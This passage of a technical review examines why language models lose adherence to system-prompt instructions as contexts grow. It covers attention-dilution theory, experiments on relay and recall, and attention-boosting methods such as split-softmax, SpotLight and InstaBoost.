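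The limit is too high to be useful for trained models at realistic lengths. The constant $C_L$ contains a factor of $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the highest and lowest attention scores. When $\Delta$ is 17, that factor is about 24 million. According to Xiang, the limit becomes informative only when $t$ is much larger than $P e^{\Delta}$, which is about 600 million tokens for a prompt as long as the vaccine request. The longest continuations in the experiments had about 2,000 tokens.

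The measured exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore consistent with the theorem but do not follow from it. The theorem also does not imply that a model must have lost its system prompt after 10,000 tokens, or even a million.

### Direct reading and relay

Xiang split each attention layer's output into the part from prompt tokens and the part from continuation tokens. This separated direct reading of the prompt from relay through the continuation.

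In untrained Pythia-160m, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the difference late in the text in every layer measured after the first, and it faded very slowly. Training weakened the relay, which explains much of why trained models lose the difference faster. In the finished model, relay still accounted for about half of the late difference from the third layer onwards. But relay and the other part partly cancelled each other in that model, so neither part's rate of fading explains how fast the total faded.

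Xiang tested whether dilution causes the fading by adding $\log\frac{q+1}{P}$ to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where $q$ is the current position. Under uniform attention, this would almost exactly cancel the dilution. The boost lowered the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m. Boosting an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation lowered it only to 0.53, so the effect depended mainly on attention to the prompt. When Xiang adjusted the boost for each head separately, the fading stopped, but perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the average loss) rose by at least 140%, meaning the model's predictions got worse.

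In these small models, dilution seems necessary for the measured fading. The test doesn't show that the fading makes a model break its instructions, because the continuation was fixed and the model had no instruction to follow.

### Does the text carry the prompt's influence?

Xiang also let models write freely, because an instruction can persist through the text it has helped to produce. For each of three scenes, two models wrote 32 continuations from each prompt. Xiang then used a simple classifier to try to identify the prompt from only the words in a short window of the output, without any activations.

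After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, compared with 50% for guessing. But in the experiments with fixed text, a difference in language faded about as fast as most other differences. Xiang concludes that the language persists because the first words are in that language and each later word continues the pattern. Still, 4 to 11 of Qwen's 32 continuations per scene switched language, mostly to Chinese.

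The result fits this explanation, but it covers only three scenes, and the classifier used only word counts. It could have missed a lasting distinction that depended on word order or on the course of a story. All the models in Xiang's study have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and those in the fading measurements were not trained to follow instructions. Xiang names larger and instruction-trained models as open questions.

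Tests with withdrawn rules also suggest that distance alone does not explain why instructions fade. *StateWise* (2026) tested conversations in which the active constraints change. Models followed active constraints less and less as the conversation went on, but they still obeyed withdrawn ones 9% to 13% of the time at every later turn. If distance alone weakened rules, obedience to withdrawn ones should have fallen too. These relapses were concentrated in rules that banned commas or digits, or that fixed the number of sentences or paragraphs.

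After a user cancels a rule, earlier replies that followed it remain in the conversation as examples, which may lead the model to keep following it. *StateWise* proposes instead that the model had the information that the rule no longer applied but hadn't learned to act on it. Further training removed most of the relapses without changing how accurately the model listed the active rules, which supports this explanation.

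### Recall without obedience

If a model can repeat an instruction on request, fading hasn't removed it altogether. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested models that developed ideas over several turns from a brief with fixed constraints. When asked to restate the brief at the end, the models were 97.3% accurate on average. The restatement scored at least 80% in all 1,423 runs where it wasn't cut off.

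Some of these runs had nevertheless broken the constraints, which the study calls "knows-but-violates". The rate of this varied widely across models, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest. The study classified only 3.9% of GPT-5.4's runs as drifting, even under prompts designed to pressure it. Zhang and colleagues also got nearly perfect answers to their direct questions at up to 100,000 tokens.

These results rule out the simplest version of the fading account, in which the information is gone. They are less of a problem for a weaker version, in which dilution reduces an instruction's influence on ordinary tokens without making it any harder to retrieve. A request to restate the brief gives the model a cue to look for it, so the prompt's tokens are likely to get high scores however long the text is. The model has no such cue while it writes about something else. In the blocking experiments by Waldis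 and colleagues, models needed access to an instruction to carry it out, but the recall results show that a model can have that access and still not follow the instruction.

Some failures don't look like fading. Zhu and Yuan describe a conversation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to answer with a numbered list of exactly three items. It wrote something close to the required list, then added an unnumbered sentence at the end. The rule clearly affected the response, but the model's tendency to add a closing remark was stronger. In another conversation, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349. Fading could explain this, but so could a failure to check the price against the rule.

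### Can a model attend too much to a constraint?

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found a case where higher attention to a constraint is associated with failure. This suggests that neglect is not the only reason instructions fail.

In one study, researchers took problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its solution, such as the length, the method or certain keywords, into constraints. They added five of these constraints to each problem and had the model solve it again. The first solution already met the constraints, so adding them should have made no difference. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, solved only 91.4% of the problems again, averaged over maths, programming and questions that combine several facts. Qwen2.5-7B solved 65.4%.

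For the maths problems, Qi and colleagues also measured attention in seven models. For each new token and each head, they found the smallest set of earlier tokens that together received half of the attention. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{share of the set that belongs to the constraints}}{\text{share of the whole context that belongs to the constraints}}$$

averaged over the heads in the last four layers. Responses that failed had higher scores than successful ones at most points, and the gap was widest towards the end.

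A failed response here is one with a wrong answer to the maths problem, not one that broke a constraint. The result therefore doesn't show that attending to a constraint makes a model disobey it. It suggests that focusing on constraints can make a model worse at its task, though struggling with the problem may instead cause the model to attend more to the constraints. In a separate test with up to 16 required keywords, models included more than 94% of the keywords on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

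As a response grows, the constraints make up a smaller share of the context, which lowers the score's denominator. If dilution were uniform, attention to the constraints would fall at the same rate and the score would stay constant. But the score rose in both successful and failed responses, so the constraints kept a larger share of the most attended tokens than uniform dilution would predict.

### A gradual decline or a sudden switch?

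An exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct suggested that a model can stop following an instruction suddenly rather than gradually. The experiment followed 26 long conversations, 14 with a ban on contractions such as "don't" and 12 with a safety instruction. The model eventually broke its instruction in 21 of them, and in 20 of those it obeyed for several turns before changing abruptly, most often around turn 10. The activations after the change were also more alike than those from turns in which the model obeyed.

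This doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady decline in *StateWise*, which is an average over many conversations. Suppose the model has a 5% chance at each turn of a conversation to stop following the instruction, and never resumes. Each failure is then sudden, but the share of conversations in which the model still follows the instruction falls smoothly, to 60% after 10 turns and 36% after 20.

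A gradual internal change can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. If the software always picks the most probable token, the output stays the same while the probability of "don't" rises from 10% to 45%, then changes once "don't" becomes more likely than "do not". The model can then copy that contraction, which makes further contractions more likely. This would help explain why the model rarely went back to following the instruction.

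The experiment also can't show that a special internal state causes the failures, because it recorded activations only every five turns and didn't intervene on them. The similar activations after the switch may simply reflect similar text, since a reply with contractions differs from one without them. The experiment used one model and so few conversations that the timing of the switch is at most a hypothesis.

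### Giving the instruction more attention

Several methods increase a running model's attention to an instruction without further training. An early one, split-softmax, comes from Li and colleagues. At each step, it adds up the attention on the system prompt to get a total, $\pi$, and replaces it with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. It then scales down the other weights so that all the weights still sum to 1. With $k$ at 0.5, the system prompt's share of attention would rise from 5% to 22%.

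Split-softmax was tested on LLaMA2-chat-70B in 16-turn conversations, with a general-knowledge test to measure how much it damaged the model's other abilities. Stronger settings made the model follow instructions more closely but lowered its score on that test. For the same drop in score, split-softmax did at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Split-softmax worked better in early turns and repetition worked better in later ones, though repetition used more of the context.

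SpotLight, by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, intervenes only when attention to the instruction falls below a target. If the instruction's current share is $\psi$ and the target is $\psi^*$, the method adds

$$\log\frac{\psi^*}{\psi}$$

to the scores of the instruction's tokens. With a target of 10% and a current share of 2%, each of these tokens counts five times as much. The new share is about 9%, slightly below the target, because the weights must still sum to 1.

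In five-turn conversations, accuracy on format instructions normally fell by an average of 18.2% from the first turn to the last, but by only 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the drop to about 5%, although Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight without repetition still gave higher accuracy than the unmodified model in this comparison.

SpotLight also increased the share of single-turn responses that met every instruction, by 5 to 11 percentage points in all seven models tested. The responses were fairly short, so dilution over a long text can't explain most of this gain. More attention to instructions evidently helps models follow them even when they have had little time to fade.

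The method slows the model down by about 6% for Granite 3.1 8B and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B on the same set of requests. It also uses more memory because it is incompatible with some caching techniques. When the target was set too high, the output became incoherent, and models told to refuse harmful requests began to refuse harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) argue in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* that a fixed boost is safer. Their method, InstaBoost, adds the same number $B$ to the attention score of every instruction token, in all layers and heads, so each token counts $M = e^B$ times as much. In their theoretical model, the instruction and the rest of the context each support certain conclusions, and attention determines which ones prevail. A boost makes the instruction harder to override, but too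 large a boost also suppresses details the language model needs for its task.

The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on some of the tasks, averaged by type.

| Task | Written instruction only | SpotLight | InstaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting an AI persona | 0.860 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.693 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
| Answering questions | 0.625 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
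| Avoiding toxic language | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

InstaBoost helped most with persona and emotion, and did not help with question answering or toxic language. Its side effects were milder than SpotLight's. When the model was told to sound sad while answering "How do you define art?", SpotLight with a target of 40% made it express sadness and ignore the question. With InstaBoost, the model stayed on topic even when each instruction token counted 19 times as much.

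A fixed boost can't suit every length of text, at least under uniform attention. Multiplying the prompt's attention weights by 19 would give the 500-token prompt half the attention after 9,500 further tokens, but 95% after only 500. This supports using a boost that grows with the text. Xiang tested one as a practical remedy, at half the strength that would cancel dilution.

Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. The boost raised the share of responses entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost. At the same strength, the boost raised perplexity in Pythia-160m by only 2.6%.

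The main side effect was that the models began to write about the instruction itself. In the larger Qwen, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. The fixed length probably made this worse, because much of that text was filler after the story had ended. In eight-turn conversations, this problem was mostly confined to the first reply. The share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to as much as 91%, but with only 32 conversations per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

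A constant boost of the same average strength worked about as well as the growing one. If the model switched to English because the instruction's share of attention kept shrinking, the growing boost should have worked better, since it counteracts the shrinkage. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from the extra attention and not from how the boost changes over time. The success of these methods is therefore weak evidence that dilution caused the failures they correct, because extra attention to the instruction may help whatever the cause. French text already in the response can also keep the model writing in French, so a boost may only need to get the model started.

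Other proposals change how attention works for all tokens instead of favouring a chosen passage. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one that multiplies every attention score by $s \log N$, where $N$ is the length of the text and $s$ is an adjustable number. A token whose original score is higher than another's by $g$ then gets $N^{sg}$ times as much weight. If $sg$ is greater than 1, this advantage grows faster than the number of competing tokens. Xiang's theorem doesn't apply to such a model, because the scaled scores have no fixed limit. Another approach replaces softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, the score gap required for this doesn't depend on the length of the text.

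Both changes help whichever tokens already score highest, so neither helps a relevant instruction that scores low. Boosting attention to a chosen passage avoids that problem, but the boost applies whether or not the instruction is due. For example, if "Ask your doctor." is due at the end of the fifth bullet point, a strong boost before then might make the model write it too early. Guardieiro and colleagues suggest adjusting the boost as the model writes, which would require some signal of when each instruction is due.
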